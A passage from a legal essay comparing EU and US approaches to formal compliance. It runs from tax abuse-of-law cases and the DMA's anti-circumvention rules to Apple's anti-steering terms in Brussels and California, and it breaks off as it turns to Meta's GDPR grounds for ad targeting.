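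The Court also limited the ban on abuse. Tax rules must be predictable, and taxpayers may arrange their business to reduce their tax. The ban does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage. Where there is abuse, the authority must recalculate the tax as if the scheme had never existed, and credit any tax the company paid only because of the scheme. As in the starch case, a finding of abuse cannot by itself justify a penalty.

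Some schemes failed on a strict reading of the text, without any appeal to purpose. A 2006 press release from the European Court of Justice describes a case it decided on the same day about BUPA, which ran private hospitals. BUPA had arranged to pay in advance for drugs and prostheses before a less favourable VAT rule took effect. The provision that allowed tax to fall due on an advance payment was an exception, so the Court read it strictly. It required the goods to be precisely identified, but BUPA's contracts referred to a general list that the parties could change at any time, so the provision did not cover its payments.

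The Danish cases of 2019 extended the doctrine. An EU directive lets a subsidiary pay dividends to a parent company in another member state without deducting withholding tax. In one case, a Danish company had paid dividends in 2005 and 2006 to a parent in Cyprus, which was owned by a Bermudan company with a US parent. The Danish tax ministry argued that the Cypriot company was only a conduit. The Dutch tax firm Meijburg describes a parallel group of cases in which loans passed through a chain of holding companies. The European Court of Justice addressed the interest on those loans in *N Luxembourg 1* (2019).

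The companies argued that they kept the exemption because Denmark had no national rule under which to deny it. Denmark had no general statutory rule against abuse until 2015, and both sides agreed that the judge-made Danish principle of taxing the reality of an arrangement did not cover these structures. The directive merely permitted national rules against abuse, and in *Kofoed*, a 2007 case about a similar directive, the Court had told a Danish court to look for a national rule or principle that it could apply.

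They lost in *T Danmark* (2019), where the European Court of Justice held that national authorities must refuse the exemption in a case of abuse even if no national provision says so, because the general principle of EU law against abuse applies by itself. The court also listed signs of a conduit company, such as passing on nearly all its dividends very soon after receiving them, or having no real activity, judging by its staff, premises and costs. The tax authority has to prove the abuse but does not have to identify the true owner of the money.

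De Broe and Gommers (2019), in *Danish Dynamite*, call the judgments "groundbreaking" because the Court confirmed for the first time that the general principle governs the directives on direct tax. Tax Journal's *CJEU ruling on the Parent-Subsidiary Directive and abuse of law* complains that the Court paid only lip service to its earlier, more lenient decisions. The complaint has some force, because the Court in *T Danmark* referred to an arrangement that had a tax advantage as "one of its principal objectives", a lower threshold than the essential aim it had required in *Halifax*. An adviser who read *Kofoed* in 2007 could reasonably have told a client that Denmark's missing rule protected it. So a firm can take proper advice and still lose under EU law. But these firms had European tax lawyers, and the companies in *Halifax* and *Emsland-Stärke* were themselves European, so unfamiliarity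 with the legal culture is a poor explanation for any of these cases.

### Purpose written into the text

The doctrine of abuse of law is of limited use against a platform company because it takes away an improperly claimed advantage, whereas a gatekeeper under the DMA is usually trying to minimise a duty. The doctrine also cannot support a fine, so legislators who want to punish compliance in form only have to say so in the law, as they did at some length in the DMA.

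Article 8(1) of the Digital Markets Act, in the version on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies with the Act's main duties in Articles 5 to 7. The measures it takes must be "effective in achieving the objectives of this Regulation and of the relevant obligation". A company therefore has to show that its measures work, not just that they exist.

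Article 13, the anti-circumvention clause, bars companies from splitting up a service to stay below the thresholds for designation. It also forbids a gatekeeper to engage in "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance", whether contractual, commercial, technical or a matter of interface design. A gatekeeper may not give worse service to people who use their rights under the Act, make those rights unduly difficult to exercise, or present choices in a non-neutral way.

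Suppose an app store must let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The store allows this only through a link that opens five warning screens, and it charges the developer a fee for each click. The store might satisfy the sentence that grants the permission, read on its own, but Article 8(1) would still require it to explain how this arrangement achieves the aim of the duty. Article 13 covers both the screens and the fee if they undermine compliance.

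These provisions are stricter than abuse of law. The clause on undermining compliance does not mention intention, so the Commission need not prove that the company set out to defeat the rule (the clause on splitting services does refer to a purpose). The gatekeeper must demonstrate that it complies. However, the Act's list of breaches that lead to fines includes the duties in Articles 5 to 7 and any measures that the Commission has specified, but not Article 13 alone. In practice, the Commission has to connect the circumvention to a particular duty, or else specify what the company must do and fine it if it disobeys.

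This weakens the claim that American firms get into legal trouble in Europe because they read literally. Article 8(1) states in plain words that formal compliance is not enough. Textualists insist on reading a statute as a whole, so a lawyer who studies Article 5 closely but skips Articles 8 and 13 isn't following their method, and is reading selectively, which is a mistake in any legal system.

A firm that reads only the words would still not learn everything the Act requires, because whether a measure is "effective" depends on aims as broad as fairness and contestability. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether its planned measures are good enough, but the Commission can decline to answer, and the procedure covers only Articles 6 and 7. Article 5 contains the duties behind the first two fines, on steering customers to outside offers and on combining personal data. The legislators presumably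 thought those duties were clear enough without the procedure, but that now seems doubtful.

The AI Act has no clause as broad as Article 13, though one of its recitals gives preventing circumvention as a reason for covering some foreign companies.

### Textualism and its rivals

In the United States, textualism as an organised movement is younger than many of the laws to which it is applied. For much of the twentieth century, American judges routinely considered a statute's purpose and the committee reports behind it. Antonin Scalia, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, did more than anyone to change this. He argued that Congress enacts only the text, that its members often have conflicting purposes, and that judges who look for a purpose tend to substitute their own. In 2015 Justice Elena Kagan, a liberal, said "we're all textualists now". She took it back in a 2022 dissent,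 accusing her colleagues of using textualism only when it suited them.

The main rival is purposivism, under which a court reads the words to carry out the legislature's purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which borrows ideas from American law to make AI models apply written rules consistently, treats both as strategies available to American judges. It also describes the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court modify or disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse. It adds that vague drafting can help a bill pass in Washington, much as it does in Brussels.

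The classic purposive decision is *Holy Trinity* (1892). A federal law banned bringing a foreigner into the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English clergyman. Preaching is surely a service of some kind, and the law's list of exceptions included actors, lecturers and singers but not ministers. But the Supreme Court decided for the church, because Congress had wanted to stop employers importing cheap manual labour. The Court said that something can fall within the letter of a statute but outside its spirit, and that the statute then does not cover it. Scalia considered the decision a prime example of how judges should not interpret statutes.

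The Supreme Court relied on a law's purpose, as it had in *Holy Trinity*, as recently as *King v. Burwell* (2015). The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Most states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges. On a plain reading, millions of people in those states would have lost their credits, and the insurance markets there might have collapsed. Six of the nine justices relied on the structure and aims of the whole law to hold that the credits were available in every state. Scalia dissented angrily. The majority's reasoning resembles that of the EU's Court of Justice.

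Literal reading does not reliably help companies either. *Bostock* (2020) concerned the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. Few members of Congress in 1964 can have thought they were protecting gay and transgender workers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a committed textualist, wrote for a majority of six that this did not matter. An employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, has treated him differently because of his sex. The words reached further than anyone had expected, and the employers lost. (The dissenters said that they were the true textualists, which suggests that the method leaves more room for argument than its admirers sometimes admit.)

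### American law against empty form

American courts were striking down hollow transactions before the EU existed. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares as a dividend, she would have owed a good deal of tax. Tax law made an exception for corporate reorganisations, which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to a second company that its shareholders controlled. On 18 September 1928 she had a new company set up. Three days later the old company transferred the shares to it, and on 24 September the new company dissolved and handed the shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and reported a much smaller capital gain.

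Gregory won before the Board of Tax Appeals, which reasoned that a detailed statute leaves little room for interpretation. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the Second Circuit accepted that general point but added that a sentence may mean more than its separate words, and that a transaction can match the dictionary definition of each term without being what Congress meant. The same reasoning answers games fray's suggestion that the DMA's level of detail might protect Apple.

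The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The justices accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits and that her motive did not matter, but they asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". She had followed the terms of the definition, but a company that existed for six days and did no business had not reorganised anything. The justices said that deciding otherwise would "exalt artifice above reality".

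The British tax authority made much the same argument in *Halifax*, when it said that an empty transaction was not really a "supply". The European court rejected the argument, declining on this point to read purpose into the words of the law as the American court had done seventy years earlier.

American judges developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory* and later cases. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* describes it as one of several doctrines that can deny tax benefits to a transaction even if it satisfies the law's literal requirements. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Under the wording in J. J. Keller's *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010* (2022), where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it both meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax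 and serves a substantial purpose of the taxpayer's apart from tax.

A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test also pays a penalty. Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022) gives the rate as 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Liability is strict, so an honest belief that the scheme was lawful is no defence. American tax law is harsher on this point than the EU doctrine, which only recovers the gain, though national laws may add penalties.

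The most important recent case involved Liberty Global, a telecommunications group whose parent company was outside the United States. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* explains that the 2017 tax reform introduced a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a new tax on certain foreign income, with different effective dates. Liberty Global designed a transaction to use the gap. In April 2026 a federal appeals court denied it a $2.4 billion deduction and imposed a 40 per cent penalty, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. The majority held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at the very least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. McElroy, Forst and colleagues say in *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial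 Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* that the court let the doctrine override the deduction's literal language. This was the first appeals court to apply the 2010 rule.

The ruling is contested. NTUF's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation*, from a taxpayers' group that supported the company in court, argues that the doctrine should be applied narrowly and only when clearly needed. Judge Eid, who dissented, would first ask whether earlier courts had applied the doctrine to that kind of transaction. In a later opinion she wrote that the majority's test gives "too much deference to courts and the government" to give taxpayers the clarity they need. The Tax Court, a specialist trial court, had also required a separate relevance test in *Patel* (2025), so American judges do not yet agree on how far the doctrine reaches. American companies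 make these same complaints about the EU in almost the same words.

Britain has moved in the same direction since the 1930s. In the *Duke of Westminster* case (1936), the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a duke reduce his tax by paying his gardener through a legal covenant instead of wages. The judges refused to look beyond the legal form of the documents. In *Ramsay* (1981), the same court considered a ready-made scheme whose steps cancelled one another out, leaving a paper loss to set against a real gain. It looked at the steps together and found no real loss. Later judges explained *Ramsay* as ordinary purposive interpretation applied to a realistic view of the facts, and Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. Halifax set up its call-centre scheme nineteen years after *Ramsay*, so its advisers had ample warning from British case law alone.

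### Where the contrast is real

The economic substance doctrine applies to tax but not to fields such as telecommunications or firearms. Outside tax, American courts are more willing to leave a gap for the legislature to close. Two Supreme Court cases about products designed around a statute's wording show how the balance between wording and purpose has shifted.

Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet without paying for it. Copyright law restricted only performances to "the public", so Aereo gave each customer a separate tiny antenna and a separate copy of each programme, and argued that each transmission was private. In 2014 six Supreme Court justices ruled against it, largely because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had brought within the law in 1976. Justice Scalia also disliked Aereo's business, but he dissented. "It is the role of good lawyers to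 identify and exploit loopholes," he wrote, and the role of Congress to close them if it wishes. His dissent clearly expresses the attitude that the popular explanation ascribes to American firms, but the majority did not adopt it.

Ten years later it won in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a case about bump stocks. A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so that the gun fires almost as fast as a machine gun. Federal law defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". Six justices held that a rifle with a bump stock falls outside the definition because the trigger moves for every shot. The government argued that this made the law easy to evade. The majority answered that a law is not useless just because it covers less than one of its possible purposes would suggest. An EU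 court applying the principle of effectiveness would have found the government's argument much more persuasive.

American law also requires clearer notice than EU law, though the difference is one of degree. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and they resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied the same idea to a regulator, setting aside sanctions against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the regulator had changed its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts. Under *AC-Treuhand*, a professional firm in Europe is expected to foresee new applications of a rule with its lawyers' help, which an American company could well find harsh.

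From 1984, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). EU judges have no equivalent rule on the meaning of the law, and in *Illumina* and the fee cases they rejected the Commission's reading. Companies notice the difference in timing, because the Commission fines first and judges review later. A company in Europe therefore has to work under the enforcer's reading of a new duty for years before a court tests it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Jarkesy* (2024) that the securities regulator must take a fraud case to a jury if it wants civil penalties.

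The contrast is weakest in competition law, the field closest to the DMA. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, bans contracts "in restraint of trade" and says little else. For over a century judges have had to decide what that means, largely by looking at how business practices affect competition, so a dominant American technology company already employs lawyers who know that careful wording will not save a harmful practice. Courts enforcing their own orders can be just as unwilling to accept merely formal compliance, as when a judge in California held Apple in contempt in 2025. A firm has better odds in the United States when it has found a real gap in a detailed non-tax statute with no clause forbidding circumvention. The DMA has such a clause, Article 13, so even a company used to the textual approach in *Cargill* can see that the DMA forbids circumvention.

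## Did Apple misread Europe, or behave the same way in California?

In January 2024 Apple published two sets of terms for apps that send customers elsewhere to pay. It published the first on 16 January in response to a court order in California, and the second on 25 January in response to the DMA. Both let developers link to their own websites and charged a commission on what customers bought there. In April 2025 the Commission and a federal judge in California ruled, a week apart, that Apple had not complied.

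This is about as close to a controlled comparison as is available on this subject, though Apple drew up the two schemes at about the same time, and one responded to a statute and the other to a judge's order. If Apple broke the DMA because it did not understand how Europeans read laws, its American scheme should have fared better.

### The European rule and Apple's 2024 terms

Article 5(4) of the DMA deals with anti-steering rules, which stop developers from telling an app store's customers about offers elsewhere. A gatekeeper "shall allow business users, free of charge, to communicate and promote offers" to customers they have acquired, "and to conclude contracts with those end users", whether or not they use the gatekeeper's platform. Recital 40 adds that developers may use any form of communication and contract. Unlike the article, it also mentions that a gatekeeper may have received payment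 for "facilitating the initial acquisition" of a customer.

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025), which fined Apple, describes three sets of terms. Under the old ones, developers paid Apple 30 or 15 per cent of their digital sales and could not mention outside offers in their apps. Apple did not dispute that these terms, taken alone, did not comply with Article 5(4). It kept them as an option and argued that the Commission should judge all its terms together, since any developer who wanted to direct customers to outside offers could switch to the new ones.

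The new terms allowed one link per app in each country's store. The link had to lead to the developer's website, open in the phone's browser and carry no data from the app, so customers had to retype details such as their email address. Apple showed them a warning screen every time. It charged 17 per cent on anything they bought within seven days of a click, or 10 per cent for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year. A developer who used links had to give up Apple's payment system in that app, and might also owe the Core Technology Fee of 50 cents a year for each installation above a million. A third set of terms, for music streaming, allowed five links and set the commission at 27 per cent.

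### What "free of charge" covers

Apple's best argument was that "free of charge" applied to communicating and promoting offers but not to concluding contracts. On that reading, a developer could advertise its website without paying, but Apple could take a share of the resulting sale. The English sentence gives this reading some support, because the words about contracts come more than twenty words after "free of charge". Apple said that the French and German versions supported it too.

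Apple's lawyers showed that they knew how EU courts read a law by arguing from its history, structure and purpose as well as its wording. They pointed out that the legislators had added "free of charge" late and that the Commission's impact assessment had never considered it. They argued that Article 5 contains duties simple enough to apply without further specification, whereas regulating prices is complicated. They also cited the rule that when language versions differ, a law should be interpreted by its purpose and general scheme.

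The European Commission first replied that "free of charge" applies to both parts of the sentence, because it comes before both and a comma before "and" marks them as a list. It conceded that the French and German texts might be ambiguous, but cited seven other language versions, including the Spanish and the Dutch, that it considered clear. Because the versions differed, it also considered the provision's purpose. It reasoned that developers steer customers to sell them something, so a fee on every sale would take away much of the reason to steer.

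The drafting history was probably the strongest evidence. According to a Council note of March 2022, negotiators had accepted the words to stop gatekeepers from getting round the duty by charging commission on transactions outside their platforms. Apple did something close to this two years later. Apple complained that the Commission was relying on a non-public document, and the Commission replied that the note was online.

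So the plain words slightly favoured the Commission, and the purpose and history strongly favoured it. An adviser who had read only the English text in 2023 could have called the point arguable, but one who had also read the Spanish text and the Council note should have told Apple that it would probably lose.

### Where purpose did more of the work

Apple also argued that to "allow" something means only to permit it. Other articles of the DMA expressly require gatekeepers to enable things technically, and Article 5(4) does not. The European Commission cited Article 8(1) in response, which requires compliance measures to be effective, and said the test was whether developers could steer customers in practice. For example, if a developer wants to announce a promotion in a pop-up message with sound, Apple must make sure that customers get both.

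Article 5(4) does not specify how many links an app may contain, whether a web page may open inside the app, or what data a link may carry. On a literal reading, these are real gaps. The Commission filled them by interpreting the article in light of its purpose, relying on recital 40 and the principle of effectiveness to reject Apple's limits on all three.

On security, the two sides swapped methods, with the Commission relying on the literal text and Apple reading beyond it. Several DMA obligations include an exception that lets gatekeepers take protective measures, but Article 5(4) does not. Apple argued that the absence of an exception left it free to impose restrictions that kept users safe. The Commission replied that the legislators had included an exception where they wanted one. It added that Apple had not shown its restrictions to be necessary. For instance, Apple had not explained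 why a developer's own website was safer than another site the developer had chosen.

The Commission accepted that Apple could show customers some kind of notice. It objected to the notice appearing after every click, and to its wording. Apple told customers in large bold type that they were about to go to "an external website" and that Apple was not responsible for privacy or security there. Apple had not tested the wording on users. It also required no such notice in the tens of thousands of apps that sold physical goods and services through outside payment systems.

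Looking beyond the article helped Apple on one point. Read alone, "free of charge" seems to leave no room for any fee. The Commission accepted, on the basis of recital 40, that Apple could charge for introducing a new customer to a developer. But it attached conditions that nobody could have found in the article:

- The fee must relate to the first acquisition of the customer, in both time and scope.
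- It must be in proportion to the value of that introduction.
- It must not include "gatekeeper value", the extra amount Apple can charge because developers have to use its store.

The Commission did not specify a fee. It suggested a comparison with what developers pay phone makers to pre-install their apps, but otherwise left Apple to set a fee and justify it. Apple said it should have received guidance on benchmarks before the compliance deadline. That complaint seems fair, since it is hard to set the right price under threat of a fine when the enforcer will only describe it in general terms.

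### The fine and the changes that followed

On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.14 per cent of its yearly turnover, and gave it 60 days to comply. The Commission found that Apple had acted "at the very least negligently", which is enough for a fine under the DMA, and did not decide whether the breach was deliberate. It noted that officials had discussed Apple's plans with the company in October and November 2023, before Apple published its terms. Apple replied that it had cooperated in good faith under a new law with no precedents. The Commission treated the law's novelty as a reason to reduce the fine, but not to waive it.

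Two months later Apple dropped most of its limits on links, allowed purchases on web pages inside apps and let customers switch off the warning. It also made its fees more complicated. According to Wolters Kluwer, Apple would take 2 per cent of new customers' linked purchases for six months as an acquisition fee, plus 5 or 13 per cent for "store services". Some developers would owe a further 5 per cent, the Core Technology Commission. The acquisition fee follows the decision fairly closely, but the store services fee is harder to reconcile with it, because the Commission had forbidden any additional fee for services linked to acquiring customers. In April 2026 *DMA Health Check* (2026), by the Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group for app developers, called Apple's commissions a continuation of the conduct the Commission had condemned.

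In August, Apple (2026) announced simpler terms that took effect on 1 October. Apple now takes 26 per cent of sales through its own payment system, 20 per cent if the app uses another, and 15 per cent if the customer follows a link out of the app. Many developers pay reduced rates. Developers may offer Apple's payment system and outside links side by side, and Apple has dropped the Core Technology Fee. Apple says the changes resolve its disagreements with the Commission "over business terms and alternative distribution". The announcement does not mention the steering fine.

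The dispute looked finished to the trade press. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU*, thought the EU was satisfied. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) is more cautious about whether the changes will make competition more effective. Publishers disagree, and Moschakis (2026), in *Publishers warn Apple's new App Store terms preserve excessive fees*, says the terms do not bring Apple into compliance. The Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle* (2026) reports that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, calls the fees a violation of the Digital Markets Act.

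The wording of the 2025 decision supports the critics. The Commission wrote that the price of a steered transaction was zero, apart from a possible acquisition fee. Apple's standard commission on linked purchases has since fallen from 17 to 15 per cent, and the reduced rate is 10 per cent, as it was in 2024. Apple gave up a good deal on the design of links, which the article does not mention, but rather little on the headline rate, despite the article's words "free of charge".

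No court ruling explains this outcome. Apple appealed against the decision in July 2025. It lost a case a year later, but that case concerned only its designation as a gatekeeper, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026), so it did not settle what "free of charge" means.

### Interoperability and browsers

Apple makes its charge of creative interpretation most forcefully about Article 6(7), which requires it to give other companies' services and devices free and effective access to the same iPhone features that its own products use. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two specification decisions on this requirement, one on connected devices such as watches and headsets and the other on how Apple handles developers' requests for access. According to Wolters Kluwer, both rest on the principle that Apple must offer outside developers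 the features it gives itself, without significant delay.

At the Commission's 2025 workshop, Apple's representatives worried that lawyers rather than engineers had begun to design its products. They objected particularly to sharing a phone's Wi-Fi history and the contents of notifications, and said that sharing the latter would mean giving up end-to-end encryption. They also blamed the Commission's broad reading for delays such as that of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, which reached EU users in April 2025, about six months after American users. By Apple's count, up to 60 per cent of developers' requests concerned access they already had or fell outside the article.

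Even so, the charge is weaker here than in the steering case, because the terms "free of charge", "effective" and "the same" features all appear in Article 6(7). In its submission to the Commission's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) comes close to conceding this when it complains that the article creates "an unequivocal right for third parties to access Apple's technologies", since the Commission did not invent a right that is unequivocal in the text. Apple overstates its case when it says that proportionality is completely absent from the text. The article permits strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the system, though it does not mention intellectual property. Apple has a better case on timing, because the duty to give competitors a new feature as soon as Apple launches it is more of an inference.

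The Commission closed the browser case in April 2025 without fining Apple. Article 6(3) requires Apple to let users remove its apps, change default settings and choose a browser from a list. The Commission had opened proceedings in March 2024, and Apple revised its design twice that year. It made the choice screen appear on each new device, gave competing browsers the same steps as Safari, and let users delete more of its own apps.

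Apple was still unhappy with the result. According to its figures at the workshop, Google Chrome's share of mobile browsing had risen from 55.3 to 59.5 per cent, while the smaller browsers had gained almost nothing. Apple complains elsewhere that the Commission's interpretations are "outcome-focused", but here the Commission accepted a fair choice screen without waiting for small browsers to win users.

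### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed *Fortnite* from its store for offering a different way to pay. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's case, including every claim under federal competition law. But she held that Apple's anti-steering rules broke California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad ban on unfair business practices.

Her one-sentence injunction barred Apple from prohibiting developers from including in their apps "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying. It also barred Apple from stopping developers from contacting customers who had given them their contact details. The injunction did not mention fees. She had written in the judgment that Apple was entitled to some compensation for its intellectual property, but found that it had not justified its 30 per cent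 rate. An appeals court upheld the injunction in 2023. On 16 January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Apple published its American terms the same day.

| | EU terms, 2024 | US terms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on linked purchases | 17% (reduced rate 10%); 27% for music streaming | 27% (reduced rate 12%) |
| Purchases covered | Within seven days of a click | Within seven days of a click |
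| Links | One, to the developer's own website; five for music streaming | One, to the developer's own website |
| Data carried by the link | None | None |
| Warning about "an external website" | After every click | After every click |
| Apple's own payment system | Developer must give it up (standard terms) | Developer must keep it |

Read literally, the judge's order gave Apple at least as good a case for its American terms as it had for its European ones. The order barred Apple from prohibiting links, and Apple replaced the prohibition with a 27 per cent fee on linked sales, which her judgment seemed to allow. But processing a card payment costs a developer roughly 3 per cent, so a linked sale saved almost nothing compared with Apple's usual 30 per cent commission. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

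On 30 April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt for wilfully defying the injunction. She banned Apple, with immediate effect, from charging commission on purchases made outside an app and from limiting the design and placement of links. She allowed Apple to show customers only a neutral message that they were leaving for another site. She also asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt proceedings against Apple and Alex Roman, one of its finance executives.

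Her findings drew on internal documents, many of which Apple had tried to withhold as legally privileged. In mid-2023 its executives compared a plan with no commission to one with a 27 per cent commission and estimated how much revenue Apple would lose under each. They knew that developers' costs for outside payment processing would probably cancel the discount. Phil Schiller, who oversaw the App Store, argued against the commission, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. Roman testified that Apple had not settled the fee until January 2024. The documents showed that it had done so in July 2023, and the judge found that he had lied under oath.

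The documents also cover the warning screen. One employee said that "external website" sounded scary, "so execs will love it". Cook asked for an added line telling customers that Apple's privacy and security standards would not apply to purchases on the web. The European warning also used the phrase "external website".

On appeal, Apple argued that a court could not hold it in contempt for violating the spirit of an order when it had followed the words. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already held in 2014 that a party can breach an injunction by violating its spirit, even while following its strict letter. In that case, the court ruled against the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd, which had passed ships and equipment to foreign affiliates after an injunction required it to keep away from Japanese whalers.

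The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple in December 2025, but held that a permanent ban on all commission was too punitive for civil contempt. It sent the question back to the trial judge, telling her to consider a fee based on Apple's necessary costs of handling the links, with some compensation for the intellectual property involved.

### How much European doctrine explains

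Apple lost in both places, and at first the American remedy was harsher on fees. The judge in California immediately cut Apple's fee on linked purchases to zero, while the European Commission allowed 60 days and later welcomed terms that include a 15 per cent fee. Before the 2025 decision, Apple had cited other jurisdictions to the Commission to argue that anti-steering rules should not turn into price regulation. But Wolters Kluwer reports that when participants at the workshop that summer asked why Apple could not offer free links in Europe as it now had to in America, it answered that the two legal regimes were different.

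*Epic v. Apple* is poor evidence that American courts read laws the way European ones do, because the Californian judge was enforcing an injunction, not a statute. Judges protect their own orders, and the Sea Shepherd rule applies to injunctions but not to statutes. An American court reading a statute with the wording of Article 5(4) might well have accepted Apple's argument that "free of charge" does not extend to contracts. The Californian judge also had detailed proof of bad faith, which the Commission did not have and did not need.

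The California case is much better evidence about Apple. Apple tried nearly the same scheme there, in its home state, in response to an order it had fought for more than two years. It had the judge's reasoning in writing, so unfamiliarity with European courts cannot explain its behavior. The internal documents concern California and do not show what Apple's lawyers thought of the DMA. Still, Apple published the two schemes nine days apart, and it would be surprising if its leaders had understood the purpose of the order but missed the purpose of the DMA.

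Apple had also done this before. When the Dutch competition authority ordered it to let dating apps use other payment systems, Apple set a commission of 27 per cent in early 2022 and incurred €50 million in penalties before the authority accepted its terms. When a South Korean law required it to let all apps use other payment systems, it charged 26 per cent. Apple responded to four legal systems in much the same way, so it is more likely to have had a policy than to have misread each of them separately.

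Judge Gonzalez Rogers called Apple's belief that she would tolerate such insubordination "a gross miscalculation". That is a mistake about how far an enforcer will go, which a firm can make in any country.

European doctrine explains part of the result in Brussels. Without Article 8(1) and the principle of effectiveness, Apple might have kept its single link, its ban on web pages inside apps and perhaps its warning screen. The doctrine explains less about why the Commission rejected Apple's fee on sales, since the law's wording and drafting history also counted against the fee. It can't explain why Apple kept offering the old terms, which banned steering completely.

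### Apple's defence, and its calls for repeal

The fullest statement of Apple's side is the submission already quoted, which is dated 24 September 2025 and is in the German parliament's lobby register. Its title identifies it as Apple's response to the Commission's consultation on the DMA, and its text refers throughout to "our users" and "our products", so it gives the company's own position rather than that of a trade association or law firm.

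Apple argues first that the Commission has made its users less safe. Web shops do not go through Apple's checks on store purchases, and links can help fraudsters and let children avoid parental controls. This argument deserves some weight. Under the October 2026 terms, children's apps may not link to outside payment pages, users under 13 cannot follow such links from any app, and those under 18 must involve a parent to pay outside Apple's system. Apple says it worked with the Commission on these measures. The Commission seems willing to accept a specific protection for an identifiable group, even though Article 5(4) has no security exception. In 2025 it rejected a general warning to adults that Apple had not supported with evidence.

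Apple's second argument is that the EU is making it give away its intellectual property, because developers use its tools and store to find customers, then send them elsewhere to pay. In early 2024, games fray predicted that Apple's final defence would be to call its fees a fair royalty. The argument has been more successful in America, where both the trial judge in 2021 and the appeals court in 2025 accepted that Apple deserved some compensation. The Commission's decision still lets Apple charge for services unrelated to steering.

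Apple's third complaint is that the Commission's demands kept shifting. It says it held more than 200 meetings with the Commission and tried to comply with the text, while officials kept invoking the law's "spirit". It adds that five of the first eight DMA investigations concerned Apple, and that the Commission held Google and Booking.com to different standards under the same article. Unequal treatment would be a serious fault, but it would not make Apple's terms lawful. The Commission's position on fees does appear to have moved between 2025 and 2026, though in Apple's favour.

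Apple wants the whole DMA repealed. Failing that, it asks legislators to repeal or completely rewrite Articles 5(4), 6(3) and 6(7), and to overhaul Article 6(4), on rival app stores. It blames the Commission's disregard for the text, but a company confident that the text supported it would mainly need a court ruling, and Apple also wants the text changed. It asks for Article 5(4) to "explicitly allow a gatekeeper to charge for services rendered to developers". It also complains that the article requires it to allow developers' promotions "without recognizing any right for gatekeepers to impose limitations" to protect users. In 2024, however, it told the Commission that it was free to impose such limitations because there was no security exception. These two readings are hard to reconcile, and the later one is close to the Commission's.

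These requests show what Apple understood in September 2025, five months after the fine. They are weaker evidence of what it understood when it designed its terms, because lawyers often ask for clearer text without admitting that the existing text is unfavourable to their client. Better evidence of what Apple understood in January 2024 comes from the meetings with officials the previous autumn and the scheme it was preparing for California at the same time.

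## Why did Meta keep changing its legal ground for using personal data in advertising?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements that it matches to individual users. To do this, it records what people do on its services and on many outside websites and apps, and links those records to their accounts. Unlike Apple, which tried one commercial idea in several countries, Meta kept one practice in one market and changed its legal justification. Its history therefore shows how much EU law allowed at each stage and what the company did as the law allowed less.

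The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of the six grounds in Article 6(1). Meta has relied on three of them for its advertising, and each gives users a different degree of control. If the processing is necessary for a contract, anyone who wants the service has to accept it. If it is based on the company's legitimate interests, the company can begin without asking, but the user may object. If it is based on consent, the company has to ask first.

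| From | Meta's ground | How users could avoid fully personalised ads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | Mostly by leaving, though some settings limited the data used |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | By submitting an objection |
| November 2023 | Consent | By paying for a subscription |
| November 2024 | Consent | By paying, or by choosing free "less personalised ads" |
| January 2026 | Consent | By the same options, in a redesigned choice |

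### Contract, and a regulator that agreed

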